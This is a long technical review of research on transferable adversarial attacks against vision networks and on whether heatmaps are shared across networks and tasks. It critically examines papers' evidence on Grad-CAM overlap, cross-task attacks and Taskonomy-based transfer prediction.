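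Measuring coverage for mismatched pairs of photographs would settle the matter. If it rose by a similar amount for them, the extra area would be responsible. The cause may not matter to an attacker, since a marmoset in the right place is useful even if the attack also put marmosets everywhere else, but it matters when judging whether the two networks rely on the same regions.

### Does better coverage cause the transfer?

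The Everywhere Attack also helps stronger attacks, such as the Logit attack, which raises the target's raw score instead of its probability. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the Logit attack's average success over four victims rises from 38.6% to 49.7% when Zeng and colleagues add the Everywhere method.

The Logit attack also shows that heatmap mismatch is only part of the difficulty. In an ordinary attack, the push on the target's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability on the surrogate. At p = 0.99 the push is a hundredth of its full size, but the attack may still need many more steps to transfer. The Logit attack keeps the push at full size. With VGG16 as the surrogate and ResNet50 as the victim, this change alone raises success from 0.3% to 10.6%, without planting any extra targets.

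Zeng and colleagues measured coverage only for the ordinary attack from VGG16, which almost never works, so their low figures describe victim models that had not recognised the target. The Logit attack from ResNet50 fools DenseNet121 70.0% of the time without the Everywhere method. If targeted transfer depends on shared regions, coverage should already be high for that pair, and measuring it would be a good test of the theory.

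Even a close match between coverage and success would not show which caused the other, as with Attack on Attention, because a victim's map may move only once the attack has fooled it. The same doubt applies to *RaPA* (2025), another targeted attack. Its figures show two altered photographs, including one of a black swan that is misclassified as a "weasel", and the maps of the surrogate and victim look more alike than under rival attacks. *RaPA* partly credits this similarity for the attack's better transfer, but the similarity could equally be a result of it. Both networks in these figures are also ResNets.

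Zeng and colleagues themselves suggest a second explanation. Their attack relies on local features because every block has to work alone, and earlier research found that attacks transfer less well when they depend on interactions between distant parts of the image. Avoiding those interactions could raise the success rate even if no heatmap moved.

### Shuffled blocks

The block-shuffling attack from the 2026 benchmark rests on a similar claim about untargeted attacks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) say that adversarial images from earlier methods produce different heatmaps on the surrogate and the victim, which limits transfer. Their attack splits the image into four blocks, shuffles them, and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. The surrogate's heatmap varies between shuffled copies, so they argue that a perturbation that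 works on 20 copies should also work on networks with different heatmaps and make those heatmaps more consistent.

The paper reports a large gain in transfer. Examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-101 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best of five rival methods. However, the paper only illustrates the consistency of the heatmaps, using a handful of images and no overlap or correlation score. In one case, the text and the caption give different networks as the surrogate. The paper also doesn't state which class the maps explain. It could be the true class, which the attack is trying to remove, or each network's new wrong answer, which may differ between networks.

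Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. Shuffling the blocks and rotating them each improved transfer, and doing both worked best. This is good evidence that the transformations help, but more varied images could help an attack for many reasons. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, drew heatmaps for such shuffled copies and found that the heat often moved off the object altogether. Their attack enlarges the blocks without shuffling them, to keep the heat on different parts of the object, and they report higher success rates. Their evidence about heatmaps also consists of pictures.

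### Classes in the picture and classes outside it

Liu and colleagues also give a counterexample to the claim that maps overlap when the class is present. Several networks classify a photograph of a snake identically, but ResNet-18's map highlights the belly, while the map of Swin, a transformer, highlights the head and tail. This single example doesn't show how often such disagreement occurs.

A larger experiment suggests that it may depend on the architecture. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the area that ResNet-18's map highlights with random noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by no more than 10% for vision transformers. Zou and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely on many of the same regions as each other, and on quite different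 ones from transformers. An advantage of the experiment is that it tests what the other networks use without drawing their heatmaps. But transformers may simply cope better with noise wherever it falls. Adding noise to a random area of the same size, and to the areas that the transformers' own maps highlight, would show whether they do.

Zou and colleagues then built an untargeted attack that also covers areas outside the surrogates' highlighted regions. Its basic version fooled nine transformer-type victim models 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the best rival. The attack also rescales gradients, so the extra areas may not account for all of the improvement. Still, spreading an attack over more of the image seems to help even when the relevant class is in the picture. The Everywhere Attack's success is therefore weak evidence that maps for planted classes are special.

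In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared VGG16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring class on 1,000 photographs. They expected the two maps to be uncorrelated, because the lowest-scoring class is not in the image and its map should be uninformative. With Grad-CAM the correlation was negative, meaning that the heat for the lowest-scoring class tended to fall where the heat for the highest-scoring class did not. Two networks' maps for an absent class might therefore agree somewhat just because both avoid the object.

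Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared heatmaps for a network's top two predicted classes, using only photographs where the top prediction was correct. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. Unrelated maps would share only about 5% of those pixels. For Grad-CAM, they could not show that the overlap was below half on ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt. On DenseNet-201, the result depended on the layer.

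The classifier's second choice is usually absent from the photograph, yet its heatmap often covers nearly the same area as the heatmap for the real class. A likely reason is that the second choice for a photograph of a boxer is often another breed of dog, and the same muzzle and fur count as evidence for both. Another possible reason is that Grad-CAM highlights the most active part of a layer almost regardless of the class. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) lends this some support by showing that Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that a network provably does not use.

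If the first reason is right, agreement between networks depends mostly on the visible evidence for a class. In a photograph of a dog, the evidence for "dog" is in one place, and any network that recognises the dog has to use some of it. The maps can therefore overlap even if the networks don't share a tendency to rely on particular regions. An attack on VGG16 adds evidence that VGG16 responds to but that may barely affect other networks, so the networks' maps for the target class have no common object to highlight.

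One could test this by drawing Grad-CAM maps from the same two networks and the same unaltered photographs, once for the class in the picture and once for an absent class. The measure of agreement would be the IoU of each map's top 20%, which keeps the highlighted area equal, and pairs of maps from different photographs would give the chance level. If visible evidence is responsible, agreement should be well above chance for the class in the picture and close to chance for the absent class. Agreement well above chance for both would suggest a shared habit, although maps that merely avoid the same object could also agree this much.

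Pasting a picture of a real marmoset into the photographs, at random positions and with opacity varied from invisible to solid, would remove that ambiguity. If agreement comes from visible evidence, the two networks' maps for "marmoset" should overlap more as the animal becomes clearer, and the overlap should be wherever the animal is.

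## Classification, detection and segmentation: are heatmaps shared?

The attacks described so far transferred between networks that all classify photographs. A self-driving car may also run a detector, which draws a labelled box around each object, and a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. In *Cross-Task Attack*, Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) claim that networks trained for the same task share their heatmaps whatever their architecture, while networks trained for different tasks do not. They argue that this is why attacks on classifiers fail against detectors and segmentation networks, and they used the idea to build an attack on all three tasks.

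They support the claim about networks with the same task by citing the car camouflage paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues, whose evidence was a single photograph of a panda. To support the claim about different tasks, they show Grad-CAM maps from a classifier, a segmentation network and a detector for one photograph, and the three maps look very different.

### Moving a map to what every task ignores

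An ordinary attack on a classifier shifts the heat in its heatmap away from the region the classifier uses. Zeng, Gong and Jiang argue that the heat may move to a region a detector uses, so the detector still works. They therefore designed their attack to direct the heat to a chosen region.

It starts by drawing Grad-CAM maps of a photograph for three networks: ResNet50 for classification, SSD for detection and U-Net for segmentation. Call these maps A₁, A₂ and A₃. Their average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the *co-attention* map:

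C = scale((A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / 3).

The *anti-attention* map is 1 − C, so it is high wherever the average is low. A separate network, the generator, then changes each pixel value in the photograph by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ResNet50 processes the altered photograph, and the attack computes ResNet50's Grad-CAM map for whichever class now scores highest. The loss is the mean squared difference between that map and the anti-attention map. Training lowers this loss over many photographs and requires no labels.

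The table gives the scores of six victim models. For classifiers, the score is accuracy. For detectors, it is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well they find the right objects in the right places. For segmentation networks, it is mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. A lower score means a more successful attack. The strongest single-task attack in the comparison combines four published techniques that help attacks on classifiers transfer.

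| Victim | Unaltered | Random noise | Strongest single-task attack | Cross-Task Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (accuracy) | 72.9 | 65.7 | 0.68 | 7.47 |
| InceptionResNetV2 (accuracy) | 80.8 | 72.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 59.4 | 53.7 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Faster-RCNN (mAP) | 51.2 | 44.7 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 76.3 | 71.2 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN (mIoU) | 70.3 | 64.2 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

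The Cross-Task Attack does the most damage to both detectors and both segmentation networks, but the single-task attack does more damage to VGG19. When the limit on the change to each pixel is lowered from 16 to 10, the two attacks do nearly equal damage to two of the networks. DeepLabv3 scores 58.7 under the Cross-Task Attack and 59.2 under the single-task attack, and Faster-RCNN scores 31.1 and 31.4. The Cross-Task Attack has its largest lead on a version of FCN that Zeng, Gong and Jiang had trained on adversarial examples. At the limit of 16, it lowers that network's score from 59.7 to 24.1, while the single-task attack lowers it only to 43.2.

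### Single-task attacks already cross tasks

The same table contradicts the explanation behind the Cross-Task Attack, because the single-task attacks in it do not fail on other tasks. An attack designed only for classifiers lowers YOLOv3's score from 59.4 to 27.1 and DeepLabv3's from 76.3 to 38.1. Measured against the scores under random noise, it lowers the scores of the detectors and segmentation networks by 78% to 91% as much as the Cross-Task Attack does.

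The remaining difference may have little to do with heatmaps. The generator was trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC, which the detection and segmentation tests also use. The paper does not name the surrogate network for the single-task attack, so that attack may also have used a less suitable one.

The Cross-Task Attack's success on detectors is hard to reconcile with its premise, because the loss contains only ResNet50's map of the altered photograph. SSD and U-Net help to choose where the heat should go, but the loss does not measure whether their maps move there. If a classifier's heatmap has little in common with a detector's, there is no reason to expect that moving one will move the other. Yet the attack damages YOLOv3's performance badly, so ResNet50 and YOLOv3 must share something that the perturbation disrupts. That could be the regions they rely on or features such as edges and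 textures.

A simple control would replace the anti-attention map with the inverse of ResNet50's own map. If the attack then worked just as well, the maps from the other two tasks would have contributed nothing. Zeng, Gong and Jiang do not report this comparison. They show that heat moves from a cow to the background as training proceeds, but they don't say which network produced the maps. If it was ResNet50, the figure only confirms that training lowers the loss.

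### Three tasks, three networks

The heatmaps that illustrate the difference between tasks come from ResNet50, DeepLabv3 and Faster-RCNN. Task and network change together, so the figure cannot show whether the task or the network made the maps differ. A second classifier would have helped, because if its map differed from ResNet50's as much as Faster-RCNN's did, there would be no reason to credit the task. Song and colleagues, whose work the next section covers, compared tasks while holding the architecture fixed.

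Part of the visible difference between the maps could also come from the choice of output to trace back. The paper's Grad-CAM formula uses a classifier's probability for one class, but a segmentation network has a score for "cow" at every pixel. Tracing back the sum of those scores would probably highlight most of the cow, while tracing back the score of one pixel on its ear could highlight only a small area around the ear. A detector may also have several boxes to choose from. The paper doesn't say which output was used for the segmentation network or the detector.

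The classifier results also raise the question of whether networks trained for the same task share heatmaps. At the smaller limit, the Cross-Task Attack leaves VGG19 with 26.5% accuracy but InceptionResNetV2 with only 0.7%, although InceptionResNetV2 is the more accurate of the two under random noise. If the attack worked by moving a shared heatmap, one would expect the two classifiers' losses in accuracy to be more similar. The difference does not refute the claim that heatmaps are shared, because two networks can share a heatmap and still differ in how easily an attack fools them.

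### A union or an average?

Zeng, Gong and Jiang describe co-attention as the union of the regions that the three tasks use, which would make anti-attention the region that every task ignores. Their formula computes an average instead. For graded maps, the natural equivalent of a union is the highest of the three scores at each place. Here are four patches of an imaginary photograph of a cow:

| Patch | Classifier | Detector | Segmentation | Average | Union | 1 − average | 1 − union |
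|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tail | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Shadow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The segmentation network relies heavily on the tail and no network relies much on the shadow, but the average gives both regions the same score. The attack would therefore try to raise ResNet50's heat on the tail to 0.7. According to the paper's theory, single-task attacks make the same mistake of moving heat into a region that another task uses. With a true union, the target for the tail would be only 0.1.

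The average and the union of the three maps are the same when all the maps agree and differ most when each task uses a different region. If the tasks really have very different heatmaps, the average is a poor guide to which regions no task uses. If the average works well, either the maps overlap more than the paper claims or the exact location of the heat doesn't matter much.

As written, the formula also averages the maps before rescaling them, so the map with the largest raw values could dominate. If the detector's raw map peaks at 10 and the other two peak at 0.1, the average is almost entirely the detector's map. The code may well avoid this by rescaling each map first.

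### An attack on several tasks without a heatmap

Five years earlier, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, had attacked several tasks at once without using heatmaps. Their method changes a photograph to lower the standard deviation of the feature map values in a middle layer of an ordinary classifier such as VGG16. They compare this to lowering a picture's contrast until its objects are hard to make out.

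The reason it might work for any task takes a little algebra. Suppose that a unit in the next layer computes y = Σ wᵢaᵢ from n feature values aᵢ with weights wᵢ. If the attack moves every feature value a fraction s of the way towards their mean, the new result is

y′ = y − s · n · Cov(w, a).

For example, the features (5, 1, 0) and the weights (2, 0, −1) give y = 10. Moving the features halfway towards their mean of 2 gives (3.5, 1.5, 1), and y falls to 6. A unit that responds strongly usually has large weights where the features are large, so the covariance between weights and features is positive and the response falls. Lu and colleagues derive a result of this kind and point out that y could be any useful activation, including one in a detector. But the derivation concerns a single linear step inside the surrogate, and the attack transfers only if the victim's features resemble the surrogate's.

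The standard deviation, like the heatmap totals in Attack on Attention, ignores location, so lowering it does not steer heat from one region to another, but it still greatly reduces the victim models' scores. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and treated each victim's output for the unaltered photograph as correct, so every score starts at 100. The table compares the attack with PGD, using VGG16 as the surrogate and the same number of steps for both.

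| Victim | Task | PGD | Dispersion Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | detection | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| Faster-RCNN | detection | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| DeepLabv3 | segmentation | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| FCN | segmentation | 15.1 | 12.4 |

Plain PGD, which is designed only to make VGG16 misclassify the photograph, severely degrades the output of all four networks. Dispersion Reduction degrades it slightly more, but the difference is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. On photographs from VOC and COCO, another standard collection, Lu and colleagues report an average detection score of 12.8 under Dispersion Reduction and 16.7 under the best rival, an attack on the classifier's loss. The 16.7 averages runs of 20 small steps with runs of 100 larger ones. In the 100-step runs alone, which match the setting for Dispersion Reduction, the rival's average is about 14.7.

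They also tested Google Cloud Vision services on 100 images per task. The text-recognition service read only 4.1% of words correctly on adversarial examples made on VGG16, and 15.9% on examples from a standard attack on the classifier's loss. VGG16 was trained to classify objects, so the words in a photograph may well lie outside the region it uses. Damage to edges and other simple features seems a more natural explanation for the errors than a shared heatmap.

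Lu and colleagues suggest that such features are similar across vision networks, and they found that attacking VGG16's middle layers worked best. But the standard deviation also fell furthest in those layers, so they may be the easiest to disrupt, whether or not they are the layers networks share most.

Zeng, Gong and Jiang call Dispersion Reduction weak, and their own results support this. On VOC photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16, it reduced Faster-RCNN's score to 30.9 and DeepLabv3's to 59.1. Lu and colleagues had reported much lower scores, 2.8 and 21.8, for networks with the same names, using VGG16. The two papers' YOLOv3 scores are similar, at 38.0 and 38.2. The figures are not directly comparable, because the attacked networks were trained on different photographs and the earlier paper doesn't give their scores on unaltered images in the same table. Still, the earlier results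 make it doubtful that an attack needs heatmaps to transfer well across tasks.

### One encoder, several tasks

Many newer systems use one large network, an encoder, to turn an image into features for several tasks. Each task needs only a small additional network, called a head. If the encoder's weights stay fixed, a heatmap of its attention weights for a given photograph is the same for every task, because the encoder computes the attention before any head runs.

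Attribution maps can differ between tasks even when the tasks share an encoder. In Grad-CAM, for example, the encoder gives every task the same feature maps, but the weights on them depend on the head. Suppose one feature map responds only to a dog on the left and another only to a fence on the right. If one head uses only the first and another head uses only the second, their Grad-CAM maps will highlight different objects and have an IoU of zero.

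In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the attention weights directly. For each attention head in the encoder's last layer, they multiplied the weights for the original image by those for the altered image and added up the products. Lowering this sum makes tokens draw on parts of the image that they had mostly ignored. The attack needs no labels or knowledge of the task. For comparison, they also ran an attack that targets the encoder's output embedding instead of attention.

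On DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, the attention attack did more damage than the embedding attack. It reduced a segmentation score from 0.450 to 0.010, compared with 0.044 for the embedding attack, and raised the error in depth estimation from 0.46 to 1.35, compared with 1.07. In classification, the embedding attack was more effective, succeeding 97.9% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the attention attack. Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters more for tasks that depend on spatial detail. That is plausible, but the classification test also used a different vision transformer and a perturbation limit one quarter as large.

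The attack works much less well when the encoder changes. In a test that matches photographs to captions, the attention attack on CLIP's vision transformer stopped it from ranking the correct caption first for 89.8% of photographs. On the same task, the same kind of attack succeeded only 6.1% of the time on a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, and 2.6% and 5.4% of the time on two other image-and-text models. The attacker had full access to the first encoder and none to the others, which would produce a gap in any case. The drop is therefore not clear evidence against the claim that the task determines what networks share. The embedding attack transfers about equally badly, so the poor transfer isn't specific to attention.

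### Four questions about the same object

Even when tasks share a whole model, an attack on one doesn't work equally well on the rest. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Object, Multiple Lies* on Florence-2, which performs different tasks in response to written instructions. Their benchmark has 3,000 photographs, and the attacker tries to make the model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog. The attacker wants the model to mention a dog in its caption, label the cat's box "dog" in detection, and call that region a dog when asked. For localisation, the model should return a box around the cat when asked to find a dog.

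The table gives success rates for attacks designed for one task and tested on all four.

| Attack designed for | Captioning | Detection | Region label | Localisation | All four at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region label | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |

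Most attacks lose much of their strength on other tasks, even though the image and the model are the same. The loss also depends on the direction of transfer. The region-label attack succeeds on localisation 72.4% of the time, but the localisation attack succeeds on region labels only 27.7% of the time. A symmetric overlap score could not explain this difference, nor the uneven transfer between VGG19 and InceptionV3.

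Part of the asymmetry may arise because localisation is easy to fool. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, developed another attack and tested it on the same benchmark at several perturbation limits. At a very small limit, it succeeded 63.6% of the time on localisation but less than 3% of the time on each of the other tasks. Florence-2 can apparently return a box around a cat when asked to find a dog, while still recognising the cat in other tasks. Success on localisation is therefore weak evidence that the attack has changed how the model identifies the object.

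The last column of the table gives better evidence that the tasks share something. For the captioning attack, suppose that success on each task fell on unrelated photographs. The share that fooled all four would then be

0.935 × 0.241 × 0.346 × 0.296 ≈ 2.3%.

The attack succeeds on all four tasks for 21.3% of photographs, close to the maximum possible of 24.1%, which is its success rate on detection, the hardest task for this attack. Nearly every photograph that works on detection therefore also works on the other three tasks. The attack may have changed a representation of the object that all four tasks use, or some photographs may be easy to attack in any task, perhaps because the real object already resembles the target.

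Zhao and colleagues designed their attack around such a common representation. It moves the features of the image tokens that cover the object towards the name of the target class and away from the names of all other classes. The attack succeeds on all four tasks for 47.1% of photographs, but for only 15.0% when it uses features from the whole image. Lin and colleagues found that confining PGD's changes to the object's box raised success on all four tasks from 24.6% to 31.1%, although success on captioning and region labelling fell slightly. The exact rates may depend on the implementation. When Lin and colleagues ran Zhao and colleagues' attack, it succeeded on all four tasks for only 35.5% of photographs, despite a perturbation limit twice as large.

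These results suggest that the object's location matters to all four tasks, but neither paper compares heatmaps between tasks. The boxes come from human annotations. All four tasks also concern the same object, so any model that performs them correctly has to use some of the same pixels. Depth estimation and edge detection would be a harder test because their outputs depend on the whole scene.

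## Twenty vision tasks compared by their heatmaps

In 2019, Song and colleagues compared the heatmaps of networks trained for twenty tasks, from depth estimation and edge detection to object classification. They wanted to predict from heatmaps alone whether a network trained for one task would be a good starting point for another. Inspired by earlier work in which one network learned to copy another's attention, they reasoned that two networks relying on similar regions of an image had probably learned related things. Their twenty networks share one encoder design, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of Zeng, Gong and Jiang's, in which the task and the network changed together.

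### Taskonomy

The twenty networks come from *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018), a project that had already measured the relations between tasks with a method that takes much more computation than comparing heatmaps. Its dataset contains 4 million indoor photographs from about 600 buildings, each with the correct answer for 26 tasks. Some tasks concern the flat image, such as finding edges or removing noise. Others concern three-dimensional shape, such as estimating depth or surface normals (the direction in which each surface faces), or meaning, such as naming objects.

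Each task has its own encoder and a decoder that turns the encoder's features into an answer. Every encoder is a ResNet-50 without pooling layers, and all the networks were trained on the same photographs with the same settings. The decoders differ because the tasks need different kinds of output, such as a picture of distances or a class label.

To test how useful one task's features are for another, Zamir and colleagues froze the first task's encoder and trained a small network to perform the second task from its features. The small network had only two convolutional layers and trained on at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the original networks, so it could do well only if the features already held the necessary information in an accessible form.

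Depth errors and classification errors have different scales, so Zamir and colleagues compared sources separately for each target. If the depth encoder's features gave a better result than the denoising encoder's on 80% of the test images, the ratio was 4 to 1 in favor of depth. They then combined all of these ratios into a final score.

How well one task transfers to another depends on the direction. Transfer worked better from surface normals to depth than from depth to surface normals, even though one can calculate which way a surface faces from the distances of its points. When Zamir and colleagues grouped the tasks by how well each one transferred to the others, the 2D, 3D, geometric and semantic tasks formed separate clusters. They trained about 3,000 transfers, some of which combined several source tasks, using 47,886 hours of processor time.

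### From heatmaps to distances

Song and colleagues tried to reproduce these relations with about 1,000 unlabelled photographs and no further training. Many of the networks have no class score, so they averaged the maps of the encoder's D output units. If Aᵏ is the map for unit k, the network's map of a photograph is

A = (1/D) Σₖ Aᵏ.

They computed this with three methods: the input gradient, gradient times input, and ε-LRP. To compare two networks, they took the cosine similarity of their maps for each of N photographs and defined the distance as the inverse of the mean:

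d = N / Σⱼ cos(Aⱼ, Bⱼ),

where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two networks' maps of photograph j.

This example uses three networks and two patches from each of two photographs. The "fog" network estimates distance as the thickness of an imaginary fog that hides faraway objects.

| Network | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Fog | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Object class | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |

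Each map has length 5, so each cosine is the sum of the products divided by 25. For depth and fog, the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the first photograph and 1 for the second.

| Pair | First photograph | Second photograph | Mean | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and fog | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Fog and object class | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| Depth and object class | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 3.33 |

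The method would recommend the fog network as the best source for depth estimation, and also as the best source for object classification.

This distance is the same in both directions, although transfer is not. A NeurIPS reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper called this a strong limitation. Song and colleagues argue that it does little harm, because only the ranking of sources for each target matters. The example partly supports them. Fog is the best source for object classification, but object classification is the worst source for fog, so equal distances can still produce different rankings. However, the distances can't show that surface normals are a better source for depth than depth is for surface normals.

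Averaging over the encoder's outputs is a more serious problem because gradient times input and ε-LRP give signed scores, which can cancel. Suppose an encoder has two units, r₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = x₂ − x₁. Both depend on the pixel x₁, but their average is x₂, so the averaged map gives x₁ a score of zero.

The map also depends on the scale of each encoder unit, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a unit by 10 and dividing the decoder's weights on it by 10 does not change the network's answer for any image. For example, with units r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, multiplying the first unit by 10 changes the map from (0.5, 0.5) to (5, 0.5), and the cosine between the two maps is only 0.77. A decoder may also ignore some of the features it receives. The maps therefore describe the encoder's features, and a difference between the maps for depth and classification does not prove that the two answers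 depend on different pixels.

### Similar maps and similar features

Song and colleagues found that the maps for depth and fog look alike, as do those for classifying objects and classifying scenes. The maps for denoising and finding 2D keypoints (distinctive points in the flat image) are also similar. The match between depth and fog is mainly a check that the method works, since both networks estimate how far away things are. The match between denoising and keypoints is more informative because their outputs have little in common.

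The maps are hard to read as explanations. The NeurIPS reviewer could not see how the highlighted areas related to the tasks. For example, the maps for 3D tasks did not seem to highlight the parts of a room that matter for its shape. The reviewer still accepted that the numerical results were good. Both observations can be right, because an averaged map may identify what kind of features an encoder has learned without showing which pixels determine the answer.

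Song and colleagues also compared the encoders directly, using SVCCA, to test whether encoders with similar maps also have similar features. SVCCA finds the main patterns of activity in each encoder, matches the patterns of two encoders as closely as possible, and averages the correlations between them. This gave a 20 × 20 table of similarities between encoders, which they compared with the table derived from the ε-LRP maps. The Pearson correlation between the two tables was 0.939, but the Spearman rank correlation was only 0.660.

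A few extreme values can produce such a gap, because they raise the Pearson correlation a lot but barely affect a rank correlation. Very similar pairs such as depth and fog may have contributed, but the 20 cells on the table's diagonal could have contributed much more. These cells compare each network with itself, so both methods give a similarity of 1 there, whatever the networks have learned.

Song and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the diagonal from these correlations, though they excluded it from another calculation on the same data. Of the 400 cells in each table, 380 compare different networks. Suppose these 380 average 0.25 in both tables, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and correlate at 0.60 between the tables. Including the diagonal would then raise the Pearson correlation from 0.60 to 0.94. It would reach 0.85 even if the 380 cells were uncorrelated. The Spearman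 correlation would rise only from 0.60 to 0.66, because the diagonal takes up just the top 5% of the ranks.

A true correlation of about 0.60 would therefore produce almost exactly the two published figures. The calculation uses a made-up mean and spread, so it doesn't prove that the diagonal was included. But 0.660 is the safer figure to quote, and even that may be slightly too high.

Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, explicitly removed the diagonal in a related comparison. Their method, RSA, measures how much an encoder's features differ between every pair of photographs and correlates these differences between encoders. The resulting similarities had an average Pearson correlation of 0.70 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with Taskonomy's transfer results for 17 tasks. Here the Pearson figure is no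 longer the higher one, but this comparison used different quantities from the earlier one, so the result is only a hint about the earlier gap.

### Predicting which network to reuse

The more important test is whether heatmaps predict transfer. Song and colleagues used ε-LRP maps of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to recommend sources for each target task. About 85% of their top three recommendations were among Taskonomy's five best sources for the target task. Random choices from the 19 other networks would meet this standard 26% of the time (5/19), so the heatmaps clearly contain information about transfer. The whole comparison took about 20 hours of processor time.

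Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some networks are good sources for almost any task. In Taskonomy's results, the network for 3D edges has an average rank of 5.4 as a source, while the one for vanishing points averages 14.2. Recommending the same few good sources for every target would beat chance without using a heatmap. Sorting the tasks by hand into 2D, 3D and semantic ones would probably beat chance too. Song and colleagues report neither baseline.

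The results also depend on the attribution method. The input gradient gave worse predictions than gradient times input and ε-LRP, and it split the 2D tasks into two groups, with edges in one and keypoints in the other. The other two methods agreed well, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Ancona and colleagues proved that they are equivalent when ReLU is the only nonlinearity. They should therefore give the same map for an ordinary ResNet-50.

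Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Duality Diagram Similarity*, tested the heatmap method against two methods that compare features directly. They objected to counting hits among the top few recommendations because this ignores the order of those few and everything ranked below them. They computed the Spearman correlation between the full predicted ranking and Taskonomy's, averaged over 17 tasks.

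| Method | What it compares | Correlation with transfer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | heatmaps | 0.605 | 3,200 s |
| ε-LRP | heatmaps | 0.682 | 5,600 s |
| RSA | features | 0.777 | 78 s |
| Duality diagram similarity | features | 0.862 | 84 s |

The last method, their own, resembles RSA but first rescales every feature to the same mean and spread, which removes the arbitrary scale of the units. They chose it from 36 variants using the same transfer results used to score it, so its score may be slightly inflated, although all six variants with this rescaling scored at least 0.84. The same rescaling might improve the heatmap method, whose maps also depend on the scale of each unit.

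On this evidence, comparing features predicts transfer better than comparing heatmaps and takes a small fraction of the time. But the test used Taskonomy's own photographs, which may not suit the heatmap method. Song and colleagues found that heatmaps predicted transfer better with photographs from COCO or from an indoor collection other than Taskonomy, and guessed that richer textures were the reason. By contrast, Dwivedi and colleagues found that feature comparisons worked best on photographs similar to the networks' training images.

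*DEPARA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up method, shows the same pattern. It combines the similarity of heatmaps with a second score, close to RSA, for how each encoder relates the photographs to one another. It also computes each heatmap for the sum of the squares of the encoder's outputs instead of their average. This prevents the cancellation in the earlier example, where the sum of squares is 2x₁² + 2x₂² and so depends on both pixels.

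The table gives the share of the top five recommendations that were among Taskonomy's five best sources.

| Photographs | Heatmaps only | Relations only | Both | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Indoor Scene | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| COCO | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

With 17 targets and five recommendations each, one recommendation changes the score by about 0.012. On Taskonomy's photographs, RSA beats heatmaps by about four recommendations out of 85, and adding heatmaps to the relations changes nothing. On COCO, heatmaps beat RSA by about eight recommendations. Heatmaps seem to carry information that the features miss when the photographs are unlike the training data, but the evidence comes from only one outside collection, which differs clearly from indoor scenes.

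Another experiment with DEPARA shows how badly heatmaps alone can fail. To classify real photographs into 12 categories, Song and colleagues started from two VGG-19 networks, one trained on ImageNet and one trained on synthetic images of the same 12 categories. They froze a network's early layers up to some point and retrained the rest on 1% of the real photographs. They also compared the heatmaps for each layer with those of a network trained only on the real photographs.

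The first and third layers of the network trained on synthetic images tied for the highest heatmap similarity, at 0.60. Reusing the first layer gave 30.6% accuracy, below the 32.3% from training a new network from scratch, and reusing all layers up to the third gave 35.5%. The 17th layer of the ImageNet network had a heatmap similarity of only 0.53 but gave 74.3% accuracy. When similarity was measured from the relations between photographs instead, this layer scored 0.81, far above the 0.06 for the first layer of the synthetic-image network.

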